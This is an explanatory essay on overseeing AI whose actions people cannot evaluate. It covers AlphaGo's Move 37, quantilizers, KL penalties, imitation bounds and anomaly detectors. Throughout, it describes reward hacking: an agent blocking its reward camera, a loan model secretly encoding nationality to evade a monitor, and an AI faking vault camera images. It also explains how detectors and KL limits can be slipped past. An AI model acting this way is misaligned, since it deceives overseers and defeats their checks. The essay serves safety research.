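# When people cannot evaluate what an AI does: familiar behaviour, anomaly detection and assisted oversight

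## What it means for an action to be beyond human evaluation

People who oversee an AI system usually judge it by its actions. They read the answer, run the code or watch the game, and then approve or correct what the system did. This works only while they can tell good actions from bad ones. An action is *beyond evaluation* when the overseer (the person, group or system that judges the AI) cannot reliably say whether the action is good, even after seeing it and hearing an argument for it. AI safety research treats such actions as a distinct problem because they can do harm that nobody corrects.

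The best-known example of a machine acting in a way that experts could not assess is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, was playing Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Lee had won 18 world titles, and AlphaGo beat him in four of their five games.

### Move 37

The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, and AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge. Players normally use a shoulder hit to press the opponent's stones down and limit their influence. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* explains that at that height, the stone seemed to do the opposite and give Lee territory. Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* describes a commentator rechecking his screens in case there had been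 a mistake. It also quotes Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo five months earlier, as saying that no experienced human would ever have played there.

For most of the game, professional commentators could not tell who was leading, although AlphaGo had estimated from about the midway point that it would win, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) reports that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said even DeepMind's team lost some confidence late in the game because the professionals kept changing their minds. Lee resigned after 211 moves, more than ten points behind. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Hassabis recalled that commentators had first thought Move 37 was a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the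 stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

In a post on Google's blog at the end of the match, DeepMind gave move 37 a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a human player, "based on our data". Fan Hui attributes the figure to AlphaGo's calculations, so it seems to come from a model of human play rather than a count from old game records. Either way, it measures what people tend to play. A Go board still has more than 300 empty points at move 37, and a strong player would almost never choose most of them, generally because they are bad moves. Hassabis says in the Google Arts & Culture piece that anyone can be original on a Go board by playing at random, and that a move counts as creative only if it also works. Humans can still find moves this unlikely, as Lee did in the fourth game with move 78, which Google's post also puts at 1 in 10,000.

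AlphaGo won the game in which it played Move 37, but winning a game is weak evidence that any single move in it was good. Lee's move 78 shows why. It won him the fourth game, and commentators called it brilliant. The next day Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank who had commentated on the match, reviewed the position and became convinced that the move should have failed, as Garlock (2016) relates in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*. Analysis by modern Go programs supports his conclusion, according to Go Magic. Within one week, experts had misjudged both moves, first taking Move 37 for a blunder and then praising a move that was unsound. Better evidence for Move 37 came later from another program, the Go engine KataGo. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange of stones first and then played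 the same move.

### Policy, reward and overseer

A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its next action, given as probabilities over the available actions. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes two neural networks, a policy network that selects moves and a value network that predicts the winner. The developers first showed the system thousands of expert games so that it learned how people play. Those games were its first *training distribution*, the range of situations from which a system learns, and a situation unlike them is *out of distribution*. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the program played against versions of itself and training strengthened whatever led to wins. The 1 in 10,000 figure is the move's probability under the policy of human players, but AlphaGo chose the move using a policy that further training had shifted away from theirs.

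Reinforcement learning trains a system to increase its *reward*. In Go, the reward is for winning. For most tasks, somebody has to construct the reward, often from human ratings, and can get it wrong. This leads to *reward hacking*, in which the system scores well through behaviour that its designers would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, attributes the problem to the gap between what designers intend and what they specify. There is no gap in chess. It is small in the video game StarCraft, though people may assume unstated limits such as a cap on actions per minute, and wide in open conversation or general computer use. For instance, chatbots trained on human ratings can become sycophantic and tell users what they want to hear.

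Developers mostly deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward so that the behaviour no longer increases it, which Farquhar and colleagues call patching. Patching requires an overseer who can see that something is wrong, so it doesn't work for actions that the overseer cannot evaluate.

### Thinking of it, noticing it, judging it

Discussions of Move 37 tend to conflate three questions: whether a person could have thought of the action, whether it looks unusual, and whether a person can tell if it is harmful. The answers can differ for the same action, so it is important to keep the questions separate.

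The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, distinguishes two kinds of strategy that an AI could use to seek power against its developers' wishes. Some strategies would be "non-human-generatable", meaning that people could not have come up with them. Some would be "non-human-detectable", meaning that people could not recognise them as problematic while the AI was pursuing them. A strategy may be both. People cannot block the first kind in advance because they cannot imagine it, and they cannot catch the second kind in progress because it looks innocent to them.

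Two of the test environments that Farquhar and colleagues built show that foreseeing a strategy is different from recognizing it in use. In one, an agent in a simple grid world earns its reward through a camera, and it learns to block the camera and then score twice. A designer might well fail to foresee that trick, but anyone who watches the agent do it can see what is wrong. In the other, a language model reviews loan applications while a monitor scans its notes for mentions of the applicant's nationality. The model learns to encode the nationality secretly and use it in the decision. Hidden codes are a familiar idea, so people could easily have foreseen this strategy, but spotting the code in a page of ordinary prose is much harder.

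Whether people can judge a strategy matters more here than whether they could have invented it. Carlsmith accepts that the problem as he frames it would go away if people could at least detect every such strategy, even those far beyond human invention. Practical obstacles would remain. A check that works may take too many resources to run on every action, and an overseer who samples only some actions can miss a plan that needs just a few steps. A check may also finish too late to stop anything, and the AI may be trying to defeat it.

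"Beyond human evaluation" is a wider category than Carlsmith's "non-human-detectable", which covers only strategies that are in fact bad. AlphaGo's Move 37 was a good move, but the experts watching it could not have certified it as sound, and an overseer with the power to veto moves might reasonably have vetoed it.

Whether an action is beyond human evaluation also depends on who is judging it and when. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Lucas Baker and Fan, 2017) describes a corner invasion that players had long dismissed as unsuitable for the opening because it gave the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo played it early and left out some of the customary follow-up moves. Professionals began to adopt moves that had looked like errors. Within about a year of the Seoul match, at least one had tried the invasion in an official game, and Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's leading players, had won a tournament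 game with another of AlphaGo's unorthodox corner sequences.

Whether an action looks unusual is a different matter again from whether it does harm. All four combinations occur:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | AlphaGo opens with a corner sequence that professionals commonly play | A chatbot assures a user that a mistaken belief is correct, because users rate agreement highly |
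| **Unfamiliar** | AlphaGo plays Move 37 | An agent blocks the camera that its reward depends on, then scores twice |

A detector that flags unusual actions would flag both Move 37 and the blocked camera. It would not flag the flattering chatbot, because people flatter one another every day. The secretly encoded loan application is harder to classify. Its text may read like any other application, but the model uses that text in an abnormal way, so whether it counts as unusual depends on whether the overseer examines the output or the process behind it.

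### Two readings of a strategy nobody understands

An overseer who notices a strange action may not be able to tell from its strangeness whether it is good or bad. This happened more than once in AlphaGo's Seoul match. Early in the fifth game, AlphaGo played a move that, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), "looked like a mistake, but could have been a creative and effective new move". Redmond leaned toward a mistake and compared it with the program's error in the fourth game. The British Go Association's report calls it a clear mistake, with Redmond estimating that it lost perhaps five points. AlphaGo won the game anyway. Late in the fourth game, when it was losing, the program had also played several odd moves that threw points away. Other baffling moves it made that week were excellent.

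Farquhar and colleagues argue more generally that when a trained agent adopts a strategy people cannot follow, and the reward might be wrong, there are two possible explanations. The strategy may be a good one that nobody had discovered, or a bad one that has taken the agent out of distribution, into situations where the reward no longer matches what the designers wanted. One would expect high reward in both cases. They add that people cannot generally be relied on to notice when this happens, let alone work out which explanation is correct.

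In Go, the rules determine who wins and no move can change them, so a policy that keeps winning is a good one whether or not anyone can explain it. A single game may mislead, as Lee's move 78 did, but a program can play the position out many thousands of times under the same rules. Most of the work people want from AI has no such measure of success. If human raters supply the reward, a strategy that fools them earns as much as one that deserves their approval. Asking the same raters to look again adds little, because it relies on the same judgement that is in doubt.

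Sometimes an overseer can simply wait for an action's consequences, in particular where the results are visible and a failure is easy to reverse. Waiting helps less against what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps together to get the high score. An early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one, as when the agent blocks the camera before it scores. There are also far more sequences of actions than single actions, and long sequences can lead into states that no person has had to judge. Move 37 was harmless but had the same structure, because its value lay in a position about a hundred moves later and nobody could have seen that value by looking at the stone alone.

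This does not imply that incomprehensible strategies are usually bad. How much an overseer should fear them depends on how much a novel strategy could help or harm, and on how likely training is to find good or bad ones. Both vary by task, and for many tasks they are unknown. Forbidding everything strange would rule out useful discoveries like Move 37, but an overseer who permits everything that scores well will eventually permit a bad strategy such as blocking the camera.

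Researchers have responded to this problem in three ways. They can *restrict* the system to behaviour that people already know or approve of, as the training method proposed by Farquhar and colleagues aims to do. They can *detect* unusual actions and leave a person to interpret them. Or they can *assist* the overseer, for example by having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, so that fewer actions are beyond evaluation.

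## Theory: does staying close to familiar behaviour prevent harm?

An overseer who cannot judge an AI system's actions may still know that the people it imitates rarely do serious damage. A system that acts much as they do should then rarely do serious damage either, even if nobody understands each action. Theorists have turned this idea into mathematical guarantees. The usefulness of these guarantees depends on the measure of closeness and on whether the system stays close to the people themselves or to a machine's imitation of them.

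A *trusted policy* is behaviour that people assume is safe in the respects that matter, usually the behaviour of human demonstrators. A *base policy* is a learned imitation of the trusted policy. Developers try to keep the system they train close to the base policy. The simplest case to start with is a perfect imitation.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* in 2015 while a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit. An ordinary optimizer picks the action with the highest expected score. A quantilizer ranks the actions that the base policy might produce, keeps the best-scoring fraction q, and picks one at random. The fraction is measured by probability, so common actions take up more of it than rare ones. With q = 0.1, the system picks from the best tenth of what the base policy would do. With q = 1, it imitates the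 base policy, and as q shrinks towards zero, it approaches an optimizer that picks the highest-scoring action the base policy has any chance of taking.

MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a system tasked with curing cancer. An optimizer with a badly written goal might reduce cancer rates by making more people die of some other illness first. People almost never do this, so the plan has a tiny probability under the base policy, and a quantilizer would seldom pick it however well it scored.

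The guarantee takes only a few steps to derive. Let B(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action a, and let c(a) be the harm that a does, which is zero or more and which nobody needs to know. The quantilizer throws away all but a fraction q of the probability and then scales up the remainder so that it adds to 1. Scaling up multiplies the probability of each surviving action by 1/q, and the discarded actions fall to zero. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking a, then Q(a) is never more than B(a)/q. Multiplying by the harm and summing over all actions gives

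Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ B(a) c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the base policy's. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has at most 10 times the base policy's expected harm, and one with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times. The overseer never has to assess any particular action, which makes the idea attractive when people cannot evaluate the actions.

Taylor also proved that no other method does better on these terms. An adversary who could choose which actions are harmful, constrained only to keep the base policy's expected harm small, would put all the harm on the action most overrepresented compared with the base policy. The worst case therefore depends only on the largest ratio Q(a)/B(a). For a given limit on that ratio, the highest-scoring choice is to raise the probabilities of the best actions to the limit and drop the rest, as a quantilizer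 does. In *Another view of quantilizers* (2016), Taylor reaches the same answer by assuming instead that the score is roughly right on average over the base policy's actions but may be badly wrong about rare ones.

The bound is relative to the base policy, so it is weaker if the people that policy imitates cause harm more often. If they cause a catastrophe once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause one in every ten thousand. The bound does not protect against common faults such as flattery, and a quantilizer that ranks answers by user ratings would favour flattering ones.

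The derivation also requires c(a) to be zero or more, so it excludes cases where human behaviour has large benefits that the score leaves out. A quantilizer may discard the actions that produce those benefits, and the bound on harm would not include that loss. MIRI reports a related weakness, that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

A harder problem is that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, as MIRI notes. A possible reason is that the increases in probability multiply. Over ten decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions more likely by a factor of ten at each step, or ten billion in total. It could therefore carry out a scheme whose harm comes from several steps in combination, like the agent that blocks the camera and then scores twice. The system could instead choose a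 whole plan at once from the best tenth of complete human plans. The tenfold bound would then cover the entire plan, but the system would also improve much less on human performance.

Critics have objected that a quantilizer is equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can output only log2(1/q) bits. Picking the best of about 1/q samples from the base policy gives a result close to a quantilizer's, and specifying which sample to use takes log2(1/q) bits, which is 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and about 20 bits for q = one in a million. The equivalence is exact only up to a constant number of bits. On this view, quantilizers are a version of an older proposal that had not satisfied researchers, which was to make a powerful AI safe by restricting how much it can output.

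How serious this objection is depends on the options that the bits are used to choose between. Suppose that the base policy sends random commands to the motors of a household robot. Nearly all such commands leave the robot twitching on the floor, so q must be tiny for the robot to make coffee, and a tiny q gives the optimizer many bits to find something strange. Now suppose that the base policy is people operating the robot with a joystick, and that they make coffee half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 will almost always succeed, and its two bits are used to pick one of four human attempts. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust very small values of q, but a weak one to distrust a quantilizer that chooses among a few ordinary human plans.

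### The KL penalty

Developers of language models usually keep a system near its base policy with a penalty instead. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe the common recipe. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text, fit a reward function to human judgements of its answers, and then train the model to maximize

expected reward − λ × KL(π‖B).

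Here π is the policy in training, B is the base policy and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(π‖B) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/B(a)).

One can think of it as the average evidence an observer would get, from watching π act, that the actions came from π and not from B. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

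Suppose the base policy assigns an action a probability of 1 in 10,000, the figure DeepMind gave for a human playing Move 37. A policy that always takes this action has a KL divergence from the base policy of ln(10,000), or about 9.2 nats. Training will still make the action likely if its reward is high enough, because the policy that maximizes the formula above multiplies each action's base probability by e^(reward/λ) and then rescales. If every other action earns nothing, the rare action reaches a probability of 50% when its reward is 9.2λ and 99% when its reward is 13.8λ. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes the action at most 1% of the time, however well it scores.

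Neither method accounts for what an action does. The KL formula contains only two probabilities, so a brilliant action and a disastrous one with the same base probability both receive a penalty of 9.2 nats. An overseer who makes λ large enough to exclude the disastrous action also excludes the brilliant one.

KL divergence does have one strong safety property. If the base policy gives an action a probability of exactly zero, then any policy that ever takes it has infinite divergence, and no finite reward can justify that. For actions that are merely rare, however, a limit on KL divergence is much looser than a quantilizer. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of ln(100), or 4.6 nats, from its base policy. Other policies at the same divergence can spend nearly all of it on one rare action:

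| Base probability of the action | KL cost of taking it for certain | Highest probability under a quantilizer with q = 0.01 | Highest probability under a 4.6-nat KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 nats | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 nats | 1% | about 57% |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 nats | 1 in 10,000 | about 38% |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 nats | 1 in 10 million | about 25% |

KL divergence grows slowly, with the logarithm of how rare an action is. If people take an action once in a billion times, the system could therefore take it a quarter of the time and still count as close to human behaviour by this measure.

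### Reward errors with heavy tails

This looseness is dangerous if the reward is most wrong about rare actions. Kwa and colleagues write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error in the reward. Their results depend on how often extreme values occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) as x grows. Financial returns are a standard example. The normal distribution is light-tailed because its extreme values become rare very quickly.

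Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. They construct it by taking all outputs whose reward exceeds a large threshold t and raising their combined probability to c/t. Since each of these outputs has a reward above t, together they add about c to the average reward. If their combined probability was originally p, the KL divergence is about (c/t) × ln((c/t)/p). With a heavy tail, p shrinks slowly enough that this divergence goes to zero as t increases.

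Suppose the base policy has a 1 in t³ chance of earning more than t. If t is one million and c is 10, the new policy behaves just like the base policy except in one case out of 100,000, when it produces an output with an enormous reward. Its average reward rises by about 10, and its KL divergence is about 0.0003 nats. Someone who saw only those two numbers would think training had gone very well. But if true value is light-tailed, it has hardly changed, because raising it noticeably would require a larger departure from the base policy.

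They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The term overstates the result, since the system only ends up no more useful than the base policy. But the same mathematics applies to harm. If the possible harms are heavy-tailed, with rare disasters of enormous size, a policy can do great expected harm with almost no KL divergence from the base policy. A quantilizer's 1/q bound holds whatever the shape of the tail, provided the base policy's expected harm is finite.

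The result for light tails is more encouraging. If V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the damage from optimizing an imperfect measure depends critically on the tail of its error.

Independence is a demanding condition, though, and Kwa and colleagues show how easily selecting for high ratings can fail without it. Suppose raters judge very good and very bad answers perfectly but sometimes score mediocre ones far too high or far too low. The ratings are right on average at every level of quality, and their errors are light-tailed. Yet nearly all the answers with the very highest ratings will be overrated mediocre ones, so selecting more and more strongly for high ratings brings average quality back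 down to the middle.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B, to score 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 texts generated by a language model. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain only about 0.03 in reward, despite a KL divergence of about 13 nats. They could not search all possible strings, and they caution that future reward functions may have heavier tails.

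Capping the reward can prevent the heavy-tailed failure, but it can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid huge losses if its reward stopped at a fixed minimum.

### Closeness to an imitation

So far the base policy has stood in for the trusted people themselves. Real developers have only a model that has learned to predict what people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this substitution can remove most of the protection. ("RL" is reinforcement learning.)

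They begin with the fact that an agent can be close to a good imitation of a trusted person, as measured by KL divergence, and still be far from the person. Suppose that the person never takes a certain action and that the imitation gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. By the usual standard this is an excellent imitation, since the KL divergence from the person to the imitation is only 0.0001 nats. An agent trained to match the imitation exactly has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does what the person never does. If two towns are each a mile from a third, they are at most two miles from each other, but KL divergence has no such rule, and it also changes with the order of the two policies.

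The order matters because training penalizes an imitator heavily for giving a low probability to something the person did, but only slightly for giving a small probability to something the person would never do. A good imitator therefore leaves some probability on actions that its training data gives no grounds to exclude, particularly in new situations. A reward-seeking agent can find those actions and take them more often.

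The paper's main theorem concerns how much the agent loses by doing this. It assumes an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that considers every computer program that could generate the data. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length), where length is in bits, so shorter programs count for more. The imitator gives more weight to programs that predict the humans' actions well, then averages all the programs' predictions by weight. No real computer can run this imitator, which represents an extremely careful and open-minded learner.

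The theorem is about moments when something unprecedented happens. An event here can be any describable feature of the history so far, such as the agent being about to send an email to the White House for the first time. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event E. Cohen and colleagues prove that when an unprecedented event E occurs, there is a policy that achieves any target level of expected utility below the maximum, with a KL divergence from the imitator of less than

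Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(s) + d bits.

K(U) is the length of a program for the agent's utility function. The program is very short if the agent just adds up its rewards. The number s combines the target with the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and a search for a good enough policy needs s to determine when to stop. The designer of the search can choose a target that makes s simple, perhaps giving up a little reward. The constant d covers a few pieces of standard code. In nats, the bound is about 0.69Δ.

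The proof pairs each program P that predicts human behaviour with a twin, P′, which behaves exactly as P does until E happens, then searches for a high-reward policy and follows it. Writing P′ takes at most Δ more bits than writing P, so P′ starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of P. The two programs make identical predictions before E happens, so the ratio of their weights stays the same throughout training. When E occurs, the twins together hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's total weight. The imitator must therefore give the reward-maximizing behaviour at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the maximizer gives it, and the KL divergence cannot exceed Δ bits.

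The argument holds even if no human ever behaved like P′, and even if the humans would never seize control of their own reward. The imitator has no evidence about what they would do after E, and "start maximizing reward" is a short enough description that the imitator cannot rule it out.

The bound also does not depend on how long the agent runs. It covers the total KL divergence of all actions from the event to the end of the agent's life. The first strange actions add a lot to this total because the imitator gives the twins little weight. Those actions are evidence for the twins, so the imitator begins to expect more of them, and later strange actions add almost nothing. If Δ were 100 bits, for example, the total would be 69 nats, which over a million actions averages 0.00007 nats per action. If each action instead added as much as the 1 in 10,000 action above, the total would be 9.2 million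 nats. For this reason Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about total KL divergence and not the amount per token. An agent with a fixed total can also imitate faithfully until a suitable event occurs, and use the total then.

The amount of human data does not appear in the bound. Collecting more affects the bound only by using up simple events, so that the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing to happen to someone in the past month with the simplest new thing in their second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the fact that reaching time step T is always unprecedented, and some enormous values of T, such as 10 to the power of a billion, have very short descriptions.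 Such an event may be extremely far away, so the result alone does not show that an agent will meet a simple new event soon. As a practical parallel, Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Measuring closeness by *total variation distance* does not solve the problem either. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that if developers limit this distance and maximize reward, only reward-optimal actions become more likely, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted person. Designers who fear near-maximal reward would want to prevent those changes. With a limit of 0.01, the agent can move up to 1% of its probability onto the highest-reward plan, even if the person would never carry it out. A KL limit would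 rule out such a plan because the KL divergence would be infinite.

The theorem has limits as a prediction about real systems. It shows that a high-reward, low-penalty policy exists, but training might not find it. Neural networks are also not Solomonoff inductors, the ideal learners the theorem assumes. Cohen and colleagues reply that a failure in the ideal case is a reason for concern as learners become more careful and open-minded. They also trained a language model and found part of the predicted pattern.

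A separate question is whether near-maximal reward would be harmful at all. Cohen and colleagues draw partly on a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell about a world with limited resources, where maximizing some of the things people value eventually sacrifices the rest. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* argues that this theorem implies harm only if the neglected things can fall far enough. In one of Neth's examples, a world starts with 2 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, worth 4 in all, and an optimizer that maximizes only happiness leaves about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. By the assumed measure of value, that is a slight improvement. From a start of 3 and 3, the same optimization makes things worse. Neth agrees that optimizing a proxy can go wrong and proposes other conditions under which it does. The danger in Cohen and colleagues' theorem therefore depends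 on the reward and the world in question.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy, called a pessimistic Bayesian imitator. Like the idealized imitator above, it weighs many candidate models of the demonstrator, but it then keeps only a set of the most plausible ones. It gives each action the *lowest* probability that any model in the set gives it, whereas an ordinary Bayesian imitator would take the average. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability.

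Suppose that only two models of the demonstrator remain plausible and that there are two possible actions. One model gives the actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%. The pessimistic imitator takes the first action with probability 60% and the second with probability 10%, and asks for help the other 30% of the time. If any plausible model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes it.

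A parameter α controls how plausible a model must be to stay in the set. If α is small enough, the true model of the demonstrator stays in the set forever with high probability. As long as it does, the imitator's probability for any action is never higher than the demonstrator's. Lower base probabilities make KL divergence larger, so a policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the demonstrator. The imitator gives probability zero to anything the demonstrator would never do, so the agent cannot do it under any finite KL limit. In the earlier proof, the twins had influence because an average gives every program some weight. Under the pessimistic rule, an action is blocked if even one plausible model gives it probability zero.

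Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as a move from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". However, the imitator is intractable to compute, and nobody yet knows how to approximate it well. A group of separately trained models might serve as the plausible set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. The true model must also be among the candidates from the start. The smaller its initial weight, the smaller α must be, which leads to a larger set, more disagreement and more requests for help.

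Those requests become rarer over time. The sum over all time of the cube of the probability of asking is finite, so that probability must tend to zero. But the agent may decline to act at any moment, so a human has to be available to take over. The protection also covers only acts that the demonstrators never do. If they do a harmful act rarely, the agent can still make it more likely within the KL limit, which is as loose as the table above shows.

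### Can a useful system stay within precedent?

Even a perfect version of this imitator would keep an agent near what people do, and it is disputed whether such an agent could do the work people want from powerful AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that the plan fails once people want an AI to do what they could not do themselves. Cohen and colleagues partly concede the point. They say their method offers a way to get "decently superhuman" performance that is not catastrophic, but not the best possible performance.

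In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a superintelligent system could not stay within human precedent even if it tried. He imagines an AI chief executive that switches its company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue. The government bans further production and the company closes, but the shareholders own the only existing teddies, which are excellent companions and raise their owners' status. Most people would need to think for some time to decide whether this was acceptable. Armstrong defines the "human training distribution" as the range of real and imagined situations about which people have at least vague preferences, and the teddies lie outside it.

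A system could avoid making the teddies itself, but powerful systems change the world around them. Armstrong points out that an AI might start a normal company and hire someone who then spends the salary on making the same teddies. The AI can foresee this and has to decide whether preventing it is worthwhile. Human precedent doesn't settle the question, so he concludes that the system must learn to extend human values to new cases in roughly the way people do. His argument is about situations more than actions. Hiring staff and placing orders are familiar actions, but a long series of them can produce a world that no demonstrator ever faced, where an imitation of human behaviour has the least evidence to go on.

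In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) consider projects on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. People can describe the result they want from such a project but not the steps that lead to it, which is why they would need an AI to find those steps. The AI would meet obstacles unlike any in its training and would have to do things it had not learned from examples.

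Participants in the LessWrong discussion also disagree about whether reward is a better guide to new situations than precedent. One suggests that an overseer who can extend past rewards to a new situation can probably extend "normal behaviour" to it as well. Another replies that reward extends further, because people can confidently reward a chess win or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. That reply is convincing for chess, where the rules define a win. A cure for malaria is harder to score, because the reward would also have to account for any harm done in finding it, some of which the overseer might not be able to see.

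Defenders of restriction can answer that many useful tasks need only a modest gain over human performance. A system that reliably worked as well as people do on their best day in ten would be valuable, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could achieve this while causing at most ten times the base policy's expected harm. Barnett and Gillen accept that AI can be safe and economically useful on easier tasks, such as writing relatively simple code, but they deny that systems limited to such tasks could dramatically speed up research.

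How useful this answer is depends on how often people already succeed at the task. If the demonstrators succeed in one attempt out of ten, and successful attempts get the highest scores, then q = 0.1 is enough for the system to succeed nearly every time. If they would succeed in one attempt out of a million, q has to be about one in a million, and the guarantee then allows a million times the base policy's expected harm. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a billion attempts, the resulting system could cause one in every thousand. Routine programming is close to the first case, while finding a cure for cancer, which thousands of people have sought for decades, is much closer to the second.

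## Theory: what detecting an abnormal action does and does not establish

If useful work sometimes requires an AI system to do things people have not done before, its overseer could allow this and try to notice when it happens. One method is an *anomaly detector*, which flags inputs, actions or internal states that are unlike a reference set, a collection of cases the overseer accepts as normal.

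In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, gave the example of a widget factory. The managers don't know exactly what makes a widget bad, but they know the average widget is good. They measure every widget in several ways and hold back any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements.

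An overseer can do the same with an AI system. The reference set might be a million past actions, and the detector might score each new action by how improbable it is under a model fitted to that set. The detector flags any action whose score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the actions that worry the overseer but also flags more ordinary ones.

The score measures only how far an action is from the reference cases, not whether it is harmful. The overseer may have chosen those cases because they were harmless, but a case can be unusual for a good reason, as when a widget is far from the average because it is unusually strong. To conclude that a flagged action is probably harmful, the overseer also has to know how common harmful actions are and how much more likely the detector is to flag a harmful action than a harmless one.

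### Rare harms and many flags

Suppose that a system takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and that a detector flags 95% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 95 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones. A flag therefore raises the probability that an action is harmful from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106, but more than 99% of flagged actions are still harmless.

The detector is valuable to an overseer who can judge the flagged actions. It cuts the number of actions to review by 99% and misses only five harmful ones. At ten minutes per action, reviewing the flagged actions would take one person about 1,700 hours, most of a working year.

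If overseers cannot evaluate the flagged actions, however, they cannot separate the 95 harmful ones from the 9,999 harmless ones, so they have to block them all or let them all through. Blocking them is worthwhile only if the average harmful action does at least 105 times as much damage as the average harmless one does good, and the detector estimates neither amount. The detector flagged the harmless actions because they were unusual, so a discovery like Move 37 is much more likely to be among them than among the actions it passed.

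A more precise detector reduces the problem, as the first three rows of this table show:

| Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged actions that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 10,094 | 0.94% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1,095 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 195 | 49% |
| 1% | 1% | 10,000 | 0.01% |

In the last row, harmful actions no longer look unusual. They resemble the reference cases as closely as harmless actions do, so the detector flags both at the same rate. It catches one harmful action out of 100, and a flagged action is no more likely to be harmful than any other. Harmful actions can look ordinary by accident, as with the flattering chatbot, or because a system has learned to make them look that way.

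### The diamond in the vault

ARC studies this problem through a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictive model forecasts what the vault's cameras will show if the AI carries out a plan, and the AI chooses a plan after which the diamond still appears on camera. One such plan stops a thief, but another lets the thief take the diamond and feeds the cameras a fake image. The two forecasts look identical to a person, but the model may have had to represent the fake to predict the image correctly.

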